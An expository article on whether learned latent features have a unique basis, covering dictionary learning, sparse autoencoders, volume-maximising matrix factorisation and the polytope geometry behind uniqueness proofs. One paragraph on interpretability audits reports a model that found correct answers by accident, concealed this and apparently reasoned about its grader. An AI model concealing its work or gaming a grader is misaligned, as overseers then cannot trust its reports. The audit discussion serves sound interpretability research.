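# Whether learned latent features have a unique basis: identifiability from volume maximisation and polytope geometry

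## What does it mean for a learned representation to have a unique basis?

A trained neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or an image, into long lists of numbers on the way to its output. These numbers are called activations, and the list at a given layer is that layer's representation of the input. Trying to interpret the numbers one at a time, by asking what makes each of them go up, mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

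A common explanation is that the numbers are measured along the wrong axes. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per concept, and each weight measures how much of that concept the input contains. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. We should be able to read off tennis, each of the two players, an event in England and a decisive victory from a good representation of it.

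A basis is a set of axes for a space, and every space has infinitely many bases. If all of them describe the activations equally well, then "the tennis direction" may reflect the method that chose the axes more than the network. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability, which is whether the data determine a single answer or fit several. The data alone never determine a unique basis for a representation, and the theorems in this field concern which extra assumptions do.

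### One data set, many factorisations

Take n data points of m numbers each and stack them as the columns of a matrix X. The model is

X = AS.

The matrix A is the dictionary. Each of its k columns a₁, …, a_k is an atom, a direction in the data space. Each column of S is a code, the list of coefficients for how much of each atom one data point contains. A data point with code (s₁, …, s_k) equals s₁a₁ + … + s_k a_k. A code is called a latent vector when we assume that it actually generated the data point. A feature is one coordinate of the latent vector together with the direction it adds to the data.

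A complete dictionary has as many atoms as the data have dimensions, and an overcomplete one has more. Overcomplete dictionaries are the relevant case for language models, which seem to distinguish far more concepts than they have dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores the extra concepts along directions that are not quite perpendicular. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates this with five features whose directions form a regular pentagon in a plane. When two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, projecting the activation onto the first gives 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference, which is tolerable as long as the codes are sparse, meaning that few features are active at once.

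Now the ambiguity. Pick any invertible k by k matrix W, and insert W⁻¹W, which is the identity, between the two factors:

X = AS = (AW⁻¹)(WS).

The new dictionary AW⁻¹ and the new codes WS reproduce the data exactly. Let the atoms be (2, 0) and (1, 1), and let W be the rotation by about 53 degrees whose rows are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying out AW⁻¹ gives the atoms (0.4, −0.8) and (2.2, 0.6). Three data points then have these codes:

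| Data point | Code with atoms (2, 0) and (1, 1) | Code with atoms (0.4, −0.8) and (2.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| (5, 5) | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| (15, 5) | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) |

For the first row, 3 × (0.4, −0.8) + 4 × (2.2, 0.6) = (10, 0), as it should. More data would not help, since every further point built from the old atoms has an exact code in the new ones. Any other rotation would also work, as would any stretch or shear.

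Sun and Huang (2025) point out in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* that an overcomplete dictionary introduces a further ambiguity. Even when the atoms are fixed, the codes are not unique, because adding any vector that the dictionary maps to zero gives another code for the same data point. For example, with the three atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in the plane, the data point (1, 1) has the codes (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (½, ½, ½), among others.

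A real transformer, the design behind current language models, also leaves room for a change of basis. Each layer reads from and writes to a running vector, the residual stream, through matrices, so one can rotate the stream and build the opposite rotation into the matrices. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) did this to a trained model, having first made its normalisation step independent of the axes. The change in the model's loss was tiny compared with the differences between random seeds.

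Elhage and colleagues also found that some coordinates in ordinary trained transformers carry far larger values than others, so training does partly break the rotational symmetry. They suspect the cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. But models that they trained with random rotations built in performed just as well, so the preferred axes seem to be a by-product of the optimiser and are unlikely to correspond to the network's concepts.

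A representation can change by more than a rotation without affecting the model's predictions. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, considers a predictor made of a representation followed by a final stage that reads it. If we append any extra number to the representation and the final stage ignores it, every prediction stays the same. We therefore cannot use input-output behaviour alone to establish any property of the representation that such an addition would change.

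### What counts as a unique answer

The equation X = AS never has a unique solution by itself, so uniqueness has to be defined relative to a criterion that ranks the exact factorisations, such as fewest non-zero coefficients or largest volume. Suppose that true factors A and S generated the data. Sun and Huang call the model identifiable under a criterion if every best-scoring factorisation differs from the true one only by a permutation of the features and a rescaling of each. The definition also allows for a partial case, in which the criterion determines the dictionary but not the codes. The three atoms in the plane show why this can happen.

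A basis still counts as unique if it is determined only up to permutation and scaling. Permutation changes how the features are numbered, which is arbitrary. Scaling changes their units, since doubling an atom and halving its coefficient in every code leaves everything else unchanged. A negative scale flips the signs of both the atom and its coefficient. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, observe that there is no reasonable way to rule this out, just as there is no reasonable way to decide whether an object's horizontal position should run left to right or right to left.

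Permuting or rescaling the features preserves each feature's contribution to each data point, which is the product of its coefficient and atom. A general W preserves only the sum of these contributions. In the table, the point (10, 0) at first came entirely from one feature. After the rotation, it is the sum of (1.2, −2.4) from one feature and (8.8, 2.4) from another, so an analyst would interpret the same point differently.

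Peng and colleagues prove a strong but conditional uniqueness theorem. If activations have an exact sparse decomposition, with a well-behaved dictionary and codes that cover a rich enough set of feature combinations, then no other decomposition is equally economical, apart from reorderings. They add that the theorem does not show that such features exist. One might even doubt the premise because the conclusion is so strong.

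### Unique up to a linear map

Many results about neural networks show only that the representation is unique up to an invertible linear map, which is weaker than having a unique basis. Nelson and colleagues describe such theorems for the last layer of GPT-type language models, assuming unlimited data and perfect training. Under these assumptions, any two such models have representations r and r′ with r′ = Wr for some invertible W.

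The theorem fixes a good deal of structure. Whatever a linear classifier can read from r, another linear classifier can read from r′, and two inputs that coincide in one representation coincide in the other. But the theorem leaves W undetermined, which is the same ambiguity the table shows. A coordinate there is 0 in one version and 4 in the other, and nothing in the theorem favours either value. The theorem therefore determines the space but not its axes, so it does not identify individual features.

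Restricting W to rotations does not by itself make the basis unique. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that independently trained transformers compute the same function in residual streams that differ by an essentially random rotation, and that one rotation matrix, fitted on a single batch of activations, carries feature dictionaries from one model to another. This matrix is useful for translating between the two coordinate systems, but it does not single out either one. If the first model's dictionary was arbitrary, its translation into the second is arbitrary too.

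### Two runs can agree and both be wrong

"Unique" has two senses, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Nelson and colleagues keep them apart.

A method has run-to-run stability, also called statistical identifiability, if any two training runs that reach the lowest possible loss give the same representation, up to an allowed kind of map and a small error ε. For single features, the allowed maps are reorderings and sign flips. True-feature recovery, also called structural identifiability, instead compares each run's representation with the latent vectors that generated the data.

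Recovery implies stability. If two runs each lie within ε of the truth, after some reordering and sign flips, then they lie within 2ε of each other. But a method can be stable without recovering the truth. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and barring ties it returns the same directions on every run. It can't recover both of the true atoms in the table, (2, 0) and (1, 1), because they are 45 degrees apart.

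Data can cause the same failure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no method that only tries to reconstruct the data can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees the same tree by the same sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". A learning method trained on similar data could return a single atom for tree and sidewalk together on every run.

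Stability gets so much attention because researchers can measure it by training twice and comparing the results. They can't measure recovery in a language model, because they don't know the true features. In practice, stability is therefore mostly useful for detecting failure. If two runs differ by more than the order and scale of their features, at least one has failed to recover the true features.

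### Sparse autoencoders, and why the answer matters

The main tool for finding features in a language model is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates another network's activations as sparse combinations of learned atoms. Its encoder turns an activation x into a code s = σ(E(x − b)), where E is a matrix, b is an offset, and σ is a rule that sets most entries to zero. Its decoder reconstructs the activation as As + b. Training adjusts E, A and b to reduce the squared reconstruction error. The code stays sparse either because training also penalises the size of its entries or, in the common TopK version, because σ keeps only the k largest. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms.

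Apart from the offset and the error, this is X = AS again, with sparsity as the criterion. Sparsity helps reduce the W ambiguity, though perhaps not enough. In the table, the original codes have four non-zero entries out of six, and the rotated codes have six. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that good scores on those two do not establish that the autoencoder has recovered a particular hidden structure. Levine asks whether the autoencoder recovers features that the network uses or imposes new coordinates that merely make the activations easier to describe. Bricken and colleagues had taken no position on this when they introduced their features.

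The question matters in practice because people use features individually. They label single features, steer with them, and monitor them for signs of trouble. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) describes steering as adding a feature's atom to the network's hidden state and letting the model continue from there. In the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model (April 2026), Anthropic examined an episode in which the model accidentally found the correct answers to a task and then hid the fact. Features that Anthropic had labelled as relating to strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during the cover-up. In another episode, a different tool showed signs that the model was reasoning about a grader, but the auditors found no matching feature and suspected that their autoencoder was too small to have learned one.

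An audit of this kind should be interpreted differently if a second autoencoder, trained on the same activations, would have split the episode among other features with other labels. (A later section covers how often features change between runs.) Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call identifiability a "bare minimum" for such uses, because if two autoencoders produce different candidate mechanisms, they cannot both be correct. But Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature can still be useful for controlling a model when the explanation of what it does inside the model is wrong. Uniqueness is therefore required for claims to have found the network's own components, while someone who only wants to control the model can test whether a feature works.

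### Hulls, polytopes and volumes

Sparsity is one way to break the tie between factorisations. The other main way is geometric, and it needs three terms.

A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. The hull of three points that are not on one line is a triangle. For the original codes in the table, (5, 0), (0, 5) and (5, 5), this triangle has area 12.5.

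A polytope is a bounded region with flat faces, such as a square or a cube. The polytopes in this field are convex, so each is the convex hull of its corners. The simplest is the simplex, which is a triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three. Assuming that latent vectors lie in a polytope limits the values they can take. In a square, for example, two coordinates each range between fixed bounds, whatever the value of the other.

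The absolute value of a square matrix's determinant is a volume. For a 2 by 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc, and its absolute value is the area of the parallelogram that the two columns span. The matrix multiplies every area by this same factor. The dictionary with atoms (2, 0) and (1, 1) has determinant 2, so it turns the triangle of codes, with area 12.5, into a triangle of data points with area 25.

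Because the data are fixed, the two volumes trade off exactly for a complete dictionary: latent vectors that spread over more volume need a dictionary with a smaller determinant. Without a further constraint, the latent volume can grow without limit, because one can always make the latent vectors ten times larger and the atoms ten times smaller. The criterion in *Polytopic Matrix Factorization* (2022) prevents this by requiring the latent vectors to stay inside a known polytope. Among the exact factorisations that satisfy this constraint, it selects one whose latent vectors span the most volume. The polytope can also rule out rotations. The two factorisations in the table have equal volume, since a rotation preserves area, but if both coordinates of each latent vector must lie between 0 and 5, the rotated vectors (−4, 3) and (−1, 7) fall outside the square and only the original factorisation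 is allowed.

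## How can maximising a volume pick out one basis?

A square centred on zero is less strict than the one from 0 to 5, which allowed no negative values. We can rotate the latent vectors by any angle, shrink them until they fit, and enlarge the atoms to compensate, so infinitely many exact factorisations still satisfy the constraint. But shrinking the vectors reduces their volume, so a volume criterion can choose between these factorisations.

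### From two unknown matrices to one determinant

Suppose that a true dictionary A and true latent vectors S generated the data, so X = AS, and that every column of S lies in a known polytope P. Determinant maximisation looks for a dictionary A′ and latent vectors S′ that

maximise det(S′S′ᵀ), subject to X = A′S′ and every column of S′ lying in P.

S′ᵀ is S′ with its rows and columns swapped. In two dimensions, each pair of latent vectors spans a parallelogram, and det(S′S′ᵀ) is the sum of the squared areas of these parallelograms. With k features, each group of k vectors spans a k-dimensional parallelepiped, and the determinant is the sum of the squared volumes. The determinant is also the product of the spreads along the cloud's principal directions. *Polytopic Matrix Factorization* points out that one thin direction is therefore enough to make it small.

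The problem looks large, since every entry of A′ and S′ is unknown, but it reduces to a single small matrix. Assume that the k atoms are linearly independent and that the true latent vectors span all k dimensions. Then X has rank k, and the rows of S and the rows of S′ both span the row space of X. Each row of S′ is therefore a combination of the rows of S, which means that S′ = WS for some invertible k by k matrix W. This is the same W that created the ambiguity in the first place. Substituting it gives

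det(S′S′ᵀ) = det(W)² det(SSᵀ).

The last factor does not depend on our choice, so maximising the volume means maximising |det W| over all W that keep every true latent vector inside P. With ten features and a thousand data points, 100 unknown entries replace 10,000 unknown coordinates. (Nobody can solve this version in practice, because S is unknown. It is a device for proofs.)

The identity matrix W = I leaves the features unchanged, so it is always allowed, and it has |det W| = 1. A uniqueness proof must therefore show that no allowed W has |det W| greater than 1, and that the only allowed matrices with |det W| = 1 are those that reorder the features and possibly flip some signs.

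### Four corners of a square

In the simplest case, the true latent vectors are the four corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and P is that square.

Let (a, b) be a row of W. It maps the corner (s₁, s₂) to the new coordinate as₁ + bs₂. The largest value of this coordinate over the four choices of signs is |a| + |b|, so all four corners stay inside the square only if |a| + |b| ≤ 1 for both rows.

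The area of a parallelogram is at most the product of its side lengths. The rows of W are the sides of a parallelogram with area |det W|, so |det W| is at most the product of the row lengths. This is Hadamard's inequality. A row (a, b) has length √(a² + b²), which is never more than |a| + |b|, and |a| + |b| is at most 1. So |det W| ≤ 1.

For |det W| to equal 1, both rows must have length exactly 1. That requires √(a² + b²) = |a| + |b|, which happens only when a or b is zero, so each row has a single non-zero entry, either 1 or −1. The two entries must also be in different columns, or the determinant would be zero. This leaves eight matrices, which only swap the axes or flip their signs. The same argument works for the 2ᵏ corners of a k-dimensional cube.

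If we rotate the corners away from the optimum by an angle θ, they stick out of the square, and we must shrink them by a factor of |cos θ| + |sin θ| to bring them back.

| Turn | Length kept after shrinking | Area kept, which is the determinant of W |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 1° | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 10° | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 90° | 1 | 1 |

Even a one-degree rotation shrinks the area by about 3%. The area shrinks most at 45 degrees, where W has rows (½, −½) and (½, ½), and the corners land on the midpoints of the square's sides, (0, 1), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). At that angle, the objective det(S′S′ᵀ) falls from 16 to 4.

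With the atoms (2, 0) and (1, 1), the four data points are (3, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). The losing basis, from the turned factorisation, has the atoms (3, 1) and (1, −1), the sum and difference of the true atoms. Its codes are sparser than the true codes, since each data point uses only one feature instead of two. If we had assumed that the latent vectors fill a diamond, |s₁| + |s₂| ≤ 1, instead of a square, the same criterion would have picked this basis, again uniquely. Both bases fit the four points exactly. The volume criterion picks one basis for each assumed shape, but it doesn't determine which shape to assume.

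### The smallest shape around the data

The dictionary that goes with WS is AW⁻¹. Its squared volume is det(AᵀA)/det(W)², so its volume shrinks by the same factor that the volume of the codes grows. Vu Thanh and Gillis (2026) use this calculation in *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* to show that, when the fit is exact, maximising the volume of the codes is equivalent to minimising the volume of the dictionary.

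The second version is easier to picture. Every latent vector lies in P, so every data point lies in the image of P under the dictionary. The task is to find the smallest such image that encloses all the data. If P is a cube, the image is a slanted box called a parallelotope. Hu and Huang's *Identifiable Bounded Component Analysis via Minimum Volume Enclosing Parallelotope* gives its volume for a square dictionary as 2ᵏ times the absolute value of the dictionary's determinant. In the four-corner example, the true dictionary has determinant 2, so its parallelogram, whose corners are the data points, has area 8. The turned dictionary has determinant 4, so its parallelogram has area 16, and it touches the data only at the midpoints of its sides.

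Minimising dictionary volume and maximising code volume are equivalent in the exact model but not with noise, so someone fitting real data has to choose between them. With noise, a practical algorithm balances volume against reconstruction error, and Vu Thanh and Gillis show that the two versions fail differently when the volume term is weighted very heavily. A very strong penalty on dictionary volume shrinks atoms to nothing. On one satellite-type image of water, soil and trees, an entire atom collapsed to zero. A very strong reward for code volume instead pushes the algorithm to assign each pixel to a single material, in groups of equal size.

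### Where the idea came from

The pixels in that example come from hyperspectral imaging, in which a sensor records the light from each patch of ground at many wavelengths. A patch that is 60% soil and 40% trees gives roughly 60% of the soil spectrum plus 40% of the tree spectrum. The atoms are the spectra of pure materials, and each latent vector lists the proportions of those materials in a patch, which are non-negative and add up to 1. The set of all such vectors is a simplex, so the data also lie in a simplex, with the pure spectra at its corners.

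Craig (1994), in *Minimum-volume transforms for remotely sensed data*, noticed that plots of remotely sensed data tend to be triangular for two wavelength bands and pyramidal for three, and proposed choosing new axes that enclose the data tightly. This led to what is known as Craig's belief, that if the data are spread widely enough, the smallest simplex around them has the true materials at its corners. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2014), in *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing*, trace the idea to earlier work in mathematical geology. Craig's approach worked well in simulations for two decades before anyone could explain why. According to the survey by Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, two independent proofs in 2015 provided the explanation, one of them in the final version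 of Lin and colleagues' work.

Volume is also used in non-negative matrix factorisation, which requires both the dictionary and the codes to be non-negative. The method became popular in 1999, when Lee and Seung applied it to photographs of faces and got atoms that looked like noses, ears and eyes. Non-negativity rules out many choices of W, but the answer is unique only if both factors contain zeros, and the spectra of real materials often have none. Minimising the dictionary's volume removes the need for zeros in the dictionary.

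The coefficients of each data point still had to sum to 1. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos, 2018) instead required each feature's coefficients to sum to 1 across the whole data set. This only fixes the feature's units, so it loses no generality. The picture of a simplex around the data no longer applies, but the algebra does, and the proof again bounds |det W| with Hadamard's inequality. In a simulation with five features and a dictionary that included negative entries, the average squared error of the recovered codes was about 10⁻¹⁷, compared with 0.75 for plain non-negative factorisation and 1.04 for the older volume method.

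The cube comes from signal processing. The usual way to unmix signals there, independent component analysis, assumes that the sources are statistically independent. Bounded component analysis assumes only that each source stays between fixed limits. Erdogan's *A Class of Bounded Component Analysis Algorithms* (2013) used this assumption to separate sources that depend on each other, by comparing the volume of an ellipsoid that measures the spread of the outputs with the volume of a box around them. *Polytopic Matrix Factorization* then applied one criterion to the simplex, the cube and many other shapes. *Normative Networks for Source Separation via Local Plasticity and Dendritic Computation* (2026) builds neural networks around that criterion.

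Qi, Chen and van der Heijden (2026), in *Identification of NMF by choosing maximum-volume basis vectors*, argue for choosing the non-negative dictionary with the largest volume, rather than the smallest, when every data point is a thorough mixture. The smallest simplex always has data on each of its faces, and a point on a face has a coefficient of zero, so the smallest-dictionary method produces zero coefficients even if the true coefficients contain none. On an artificial data set of sediment samples with four true components and no zero coefficients, this method returned a first atom that was about 0.92 of the true one, plus 0.05 of the third and 0.03 of the fourth. The largest-dictionary method came closer to the truth. The paper also proves a uniqueness theorem for the largest dictionary, which requires zeros in the dictionary rather than in the coefficients. Either criterion can therefore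 guarantee a unique answer, but which one to trust depends on properties of A and S that must be known separately.

### When the corners are in the data

The four-corner example was easy because the data included every corner. Early theorems also assumed this. For non-negative codes the assumption is called separability, and it means that each feature has at least one data point containing that feature and no other. In hyperspectral imaging, such a point is a pure pixel, which covers a patch of ground with only one material in it. In a collection of documents, it can be a word that appears in only one topic.

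Under separability, the atoms are among the data, up to scale, and are easy to find. If each point's coefficients sum to 1, every data point is a weighted average of the atoms, and an average can't be longer than the longest vector in it. So the longest data point is an atom. The successive projection algorithm, described in Fu and colleagues' survey, picks that point, removes its direction from all the data, picks the point with the longest remaining vector, and repeats until it has k atoms. The survey notes that the algorithm tolerates some noise, though an early mistake carries over into the later steps. Without separability, the smallest enclosing simplex is much harder to find. Lin and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general. Practical algorithms may therefore stop at a larger simplex, which the uniqueness theorem doesn't cover.

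A simplex with k features has only k corners, and real data may not contain them. A large image may well include a pure pixel of each material, but it will have none if every patch of ground is mixed. For a language model, separability would require an activation for each feature that contains only that feature, such as tennis alone.

A cube is far worse, because the early theorem for it needed a point at every corner, and there are 1,024 corners with ten features and over a million with twenty. If we draw ten coordinates independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance of landing exactly on a corner is zero, and the chance that all ten come within 0.1 of −1 or 1 is one in ten billion.

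The data usually don't need to include the corners. Lin and colleagues prove that the corners are required with two materials, because the data then lie on a line segment and the smallest segment containing them ends at the outermost data points. With three or more materials, it is enough for the data to spread widely in every direction. Hu and Huang recovered ten bounded features exactly from 100 data points, fewer than a tenth of the number of corners, when enough of the coordinates were at their limits.

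### Looking for faces instead of corners

If the data don't include the polytope's corners, it may still be possible to identify its faces from the data. A different formulation does this directly, using the polar set, which is the set of all vectors whose inner product with every point of a given set is at most 1.

The four-corner proof already used a polar. A row (a, b) of W was allowed only if its inner product with every corner was at most 1, so the allowed rows formed the polar of the square, which is the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 1. Maximising |det W| meant choosing two vectors in this diamond that span as much area as possible, and the best choices are its corners, (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). The sides of the square face in these same directions. In general, if zero lies inside a polytope, each face of the polytope corresponds to one corner of its polar. A larger set has a smaller polar because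 it imposes more conditions.

*Dual Simplex Volume Maximization for Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (Abdolali, Barbarino and Gillis, 2024) applies this to the simplex. The method shifts the data so that zero lies inside the cloud, and reduces them to k − 1 dimensions, the dimension of a simplex with k corners. It then looks for k vectors that form a simplex of the largest possible volume, where each vector must have an inner product of at most 1 with every data point. Each vector describes one face of a simplex around the data, and the faces determine the corners, which are the atoms.

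This is not quite equivalent to the minimum-volume problem, because the polar depends on where zero is. A line segment, the simplest simplex, shows the difference. The polar of the segment from −1 to 1 is the same segment, with length 2. If we move zero close to one end, so that the segment runs from −1.8 to 0.2, the polar runs from about −0.56 to 5 and has length 5.56. When a face is close to zero, the corresponding corner of the polar is far from zero, so a badly placed zero can make the wrong simplex look best.

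Abdolali and colleagues prove that, for widely spread data, the largest polar simplex gives the true atoms if zero is at the atoms' average. That average is unknown in advance, but placing zero anywhere else makes the largest polar volume strictly bigger, as it did for the segment. Their method therefore searches for the position of zero that minimises the largest polar simplex's volume. If the data are separable, any position inside the cloud works.

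## How widely must the data be spread for the answer to be unique?

Theorems that don't require data at the corners assume instead that the data are widely spread. The exact amount of spread matters, as an example with eight latent vectors shows. The vectors are (±1, ±t) and (±t, ±1), where t is between 0 and 1. At t = 1 they coincide with the four corners of the square from the previous section, and at t = 0 they are the midpoints of its sides. In between, they are the corners of an octagon, which is the square with its corners cut off, and a smaller t cuts off more.

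### An octagon inside a square

The assumed polytope is still the whole square, so we want the matrix W with the largest |det W| that keeps all eight vectors inside it. A row (a, b) of W is allowed if

|a| + t|b| ≤ 1 and t|a| + |b| ≤ 1.

The allowed rows form a second octagon, with corners at (±1, 0), (0, ±1) and (±1/(1+t), ±1/(1+t)).

This small problem has an exact solution. The determinant is linear in each row separately, so it reaches its maximum when both rows are corners of the second octagon. Two different axis rows give the true basis, with |det W| = 1. An axis row and a diagonal row give |det W| = 1/(1+t), which is never more than 1. Two perpendicular diagonal rows, (1, 1)/(1+t) and (1, −1)/(1+t), give a basis rotated by 45 degrees, with |det W| = 2/(1+t)².

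| t | Determinant of the turned basis | Best basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | true |
| 0.5 | 0.889 | true |
| √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 | 1 | tie |
| 0.4 | 1.02 | turned |
| 0 | 2 | turned |

At t = 0.4, determinant maximisation has a unique solution, up to order and sign, but it is not the true basis. If the true atoms are (2, 0) and (1, 1), it returns (2.1, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). The latent vector (1, 0.4) produces the data point (2.4, 0.4), which the wrong basis reproduces exactly as 1 × (2.1, 0.7) + 3/7 × (0.7, −0.7). The other seven points also fit exactly, with coefficients within the square. A perfect optimiser would return these wrong atoms on every run, so the method would be stable across runs without recovering the true features.

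Here several bases tie for first place only at t = √2 − 1, so at any other value too little spread produces no tie to warn the analyst. Comparing the data with an ellipsoid shows where this number comes from and what replaces it for other shapes and more features.

### Polar sets reverse inclusion

The second octagon is the polar of the first, which is the set of all vectors whose inner product with every point of the first octagon is at most 1. Testing a vector against the eight data points is enough, because every point in their convex hull is a weighted average of them. The vector's inner product with that point is the same weighted average of its inner products with the data points, so it can't exceed 1 if none of them does.

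If a set K lies inside a set L, then the polar of L lies inside the polar of K, because the larger set imposes more conditions on the points in its polar.

Balls have simple polars. The largest inner product between a vector w and a point of a ball of radius r around zero is r times the length of w, which the point in the direction of w attains. The polar of the ball is therefore a ball of radius 1/r, and the unit ball is its own polar. We can now translate a statement about data into one about the rows of W. If the convex hull of the latent vectors contains the unit ball and lies inside the square, then

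square ⊇ hull ⊇ unit ball becomes diamond ⊆ polar of the hull ⊆ unit ball.

So data that spread beyond the ball force every allowed row of W to have length at most 1.

### The largest ellipsoid inside a polytope

An ellipsoid is the image of a ball under a linear map, possibly shifted. Fritz John proved in 1948 that every convex body (a closed, bounded convex region with nonzero volume) contains exactly one ellipsoid of maximum volume. For a polytope, this is called the maximum-volume inscribed ellipsoid.

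John also gave a test for when this ellipsoid is the unit ball. The ball must lie inside the body, and there must be points u₁, …, u_m where the ball's surface touches the body's boundary, with positive weights c₁, …, c_m, such that

c₁u₁ + … + c_m u_m = 0 and c₁u₁u₁ᵀ + … + c_m u_m u_mᵀ = I.

Here I is the identity matrix, and uuᵀ is the square matrix of all products of two coordinates of u. *Ellipsoids of maximal volume in convex bodies* interprets the equations as conditions on weights placed at the contact points. The first equation puts the centre of mass at zero, so the contact points cannot all lie on one side of the ball. The second spreads the weights equally in every direction, so the points cannot all lie close to a plane or other flat slice through the centre. According to *An Arithmetic Proof of John's Ellipsoid Theorem* (2012), John proved that the equations hold whenever the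 unit ball is the largest ellipsoid, and Pełczyński and Ball proved the converse.

A cube with coordinates between −1 and 1 passes the test. The unit ball touches it at the centres of its faces, which are the axis vectors e₁, …, e_k and their negatives. With a weight of ½ on each point, opposite points cancel in the first equation, and the sum in the second is the identity. A rectangle 4 wide and 2 high fails because the unit disc touches it only at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and no weights on these two points produce any spread in the horizontal direction. The disc can grow sideways inside the rectangle into an ellipse twice as wide as it is high.

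The largest ellipsoid inside a polytope may be far from the polytope's corners. *Banach-Mazur distance and related methods of comparing convex bodies* (2026) gives John's bound, under which a convex body in n dimensions fits inside a suitable inscribed ellipsoid enlarged by a factor of n. For bodies symmetric about their centre, a factor of √n is enough. A ten-dimensional cube reaches the symmetric bound, since its corners are √10 ≈ 3.16 times as far from the centre as the surface of its inscribed ball.

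### The sufficiently scattered condition

Tatli and Erdogan use this ellipsoid as their measure of spread in *Polytopic Matrix Factorization*. Latent vectors in a polytope P are sufficiently scattered if they satisfy two requirements:

- Containment: their convex hull contains the maximum-volume inscribed ellipsoid of P.
- Tangency: the hull touches the ellipsoid's surface only where P itself touches it.

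Tatli and Erdogan state the tangency condition using polars taken about the ellipsoid's centre. The polar of the hull may meet the boundary of the ellipsoid's polar only at the corners of P's polar. So for the square, the only allowed rows of length 1 are (±1, 0) and (0, ±1).

The octagon's vertical and horizontal sides are at distance 1 from the centre, and its slanted sides are at distance (1+t)/√2. At t = 0.5 the slanted sides are 1.06 away, so the octagon contains the unit disc and touches it only on the vertical and horizontal sides. Both requirements hold. At t = 0.4 the slanted sides are 0.99 away, so the disc extends about 1% beyond them. Containment fails, and the turned basis does better than the original. At t = √2 − 1 the slanted sides touch the disc. Containment holds, but the disc touches the hull at four points where it doesn't touch the square, so tangency fails and the two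 bases tie.

The condition applies to the true latent vectors, and the recovered ones can pass it when the true ones do not. For these eight points, the turned basis gives latent vectors of the same form, with t replaced by (1−t)/(1+t). If t is really 0.4, the wrong answer is an octagon with t ≈ 0.43, which is sufficiently scattered. An analyst who checked only the recovered vectors would correctly conclude that the criterion has a unique optimum, but might also conclude that it had found the truth. (A later section considers whether the condition can be tested on data at all.)

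### The proof for the cube

Suppose X = AS, where the k atoms of A are linearly independent and the columns of S lie in the k-dimensional cube and are sufficiently scattered. Then Tatli and Erdogan prove that every solution of the determinant maximisation problem recovers the true features, up to order and sign. As before, the problem reduces to maximising |det W| while keeping the columns of WS inside the cube. The rest of the proof has three steps.

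**The rows of W lie in the unit ball.** Let w be a row of W. The cube constraint limits every new coordinate to at most 1, so w has an inner product of at most 1 with every true latent vector, and therefore with every point of their convex hull. This means w lies in the polar of the hull. By containment, the hull includes the unit ball, so the hull's polar lies inside the polar of the unit ball, which is the unit ball itself. Hence w has length at most 1.

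**An optimal W is orthogonal.** By Hadamard's inequality, |det W| is at most the product of the row lengths, which is now at most 1. The identity matrix is always allowed and has determinant 1, so an optimal W must also have |det W| = 1. This requires every row to have length 1 and the rows to be mutually perpendicular. W is therefore orthogonal, meaning that it rotates the space, possibly with a reflection. This step needs no new assumption about the spread of the data.

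**The rows are signed axis vectors.** Each row of an optimal W lies both in the polar of the hull and on the unit sphere. By tangency, the only points in both sets are the corners of the cube's polar, which are the axis vectors and their negatives. The rows are perpendicular, so no two use the same axis, and W can only reorder the features and flip their signs. This is the only step that uses tangency.

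The four-corner proof in the previous section had the same structure, but there the polar was simple enough to write down directly. The general proof requires only that the polar fit inside a ball and that we know where it touches the ball's surface.

The proof does not assume that the features are independent or follow a particular distribution. It depends only on the convex hull of the data, so adding points inside the hull would not change the result.

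### What the condition requires of a data set

The ball touches the cube at the centre of each face, so the convex hull of the data can contain the ball only if it contains all of these centres. A weighted average of points in the cube can lie on a face only if every point with positive weight lies on that face. Each feature must therefore reach both of its limits exactly, and the data points at each limit must have a weighted average in which every other feature is zero. Because the ball's surface is smooth, the hull must also be flat where it touches the ball, which takes at least k data points on each of the 2k faces. With ten features, each of the 20 faces needs at least ten points, though one point can count for several faces if several of its features are at their limits.

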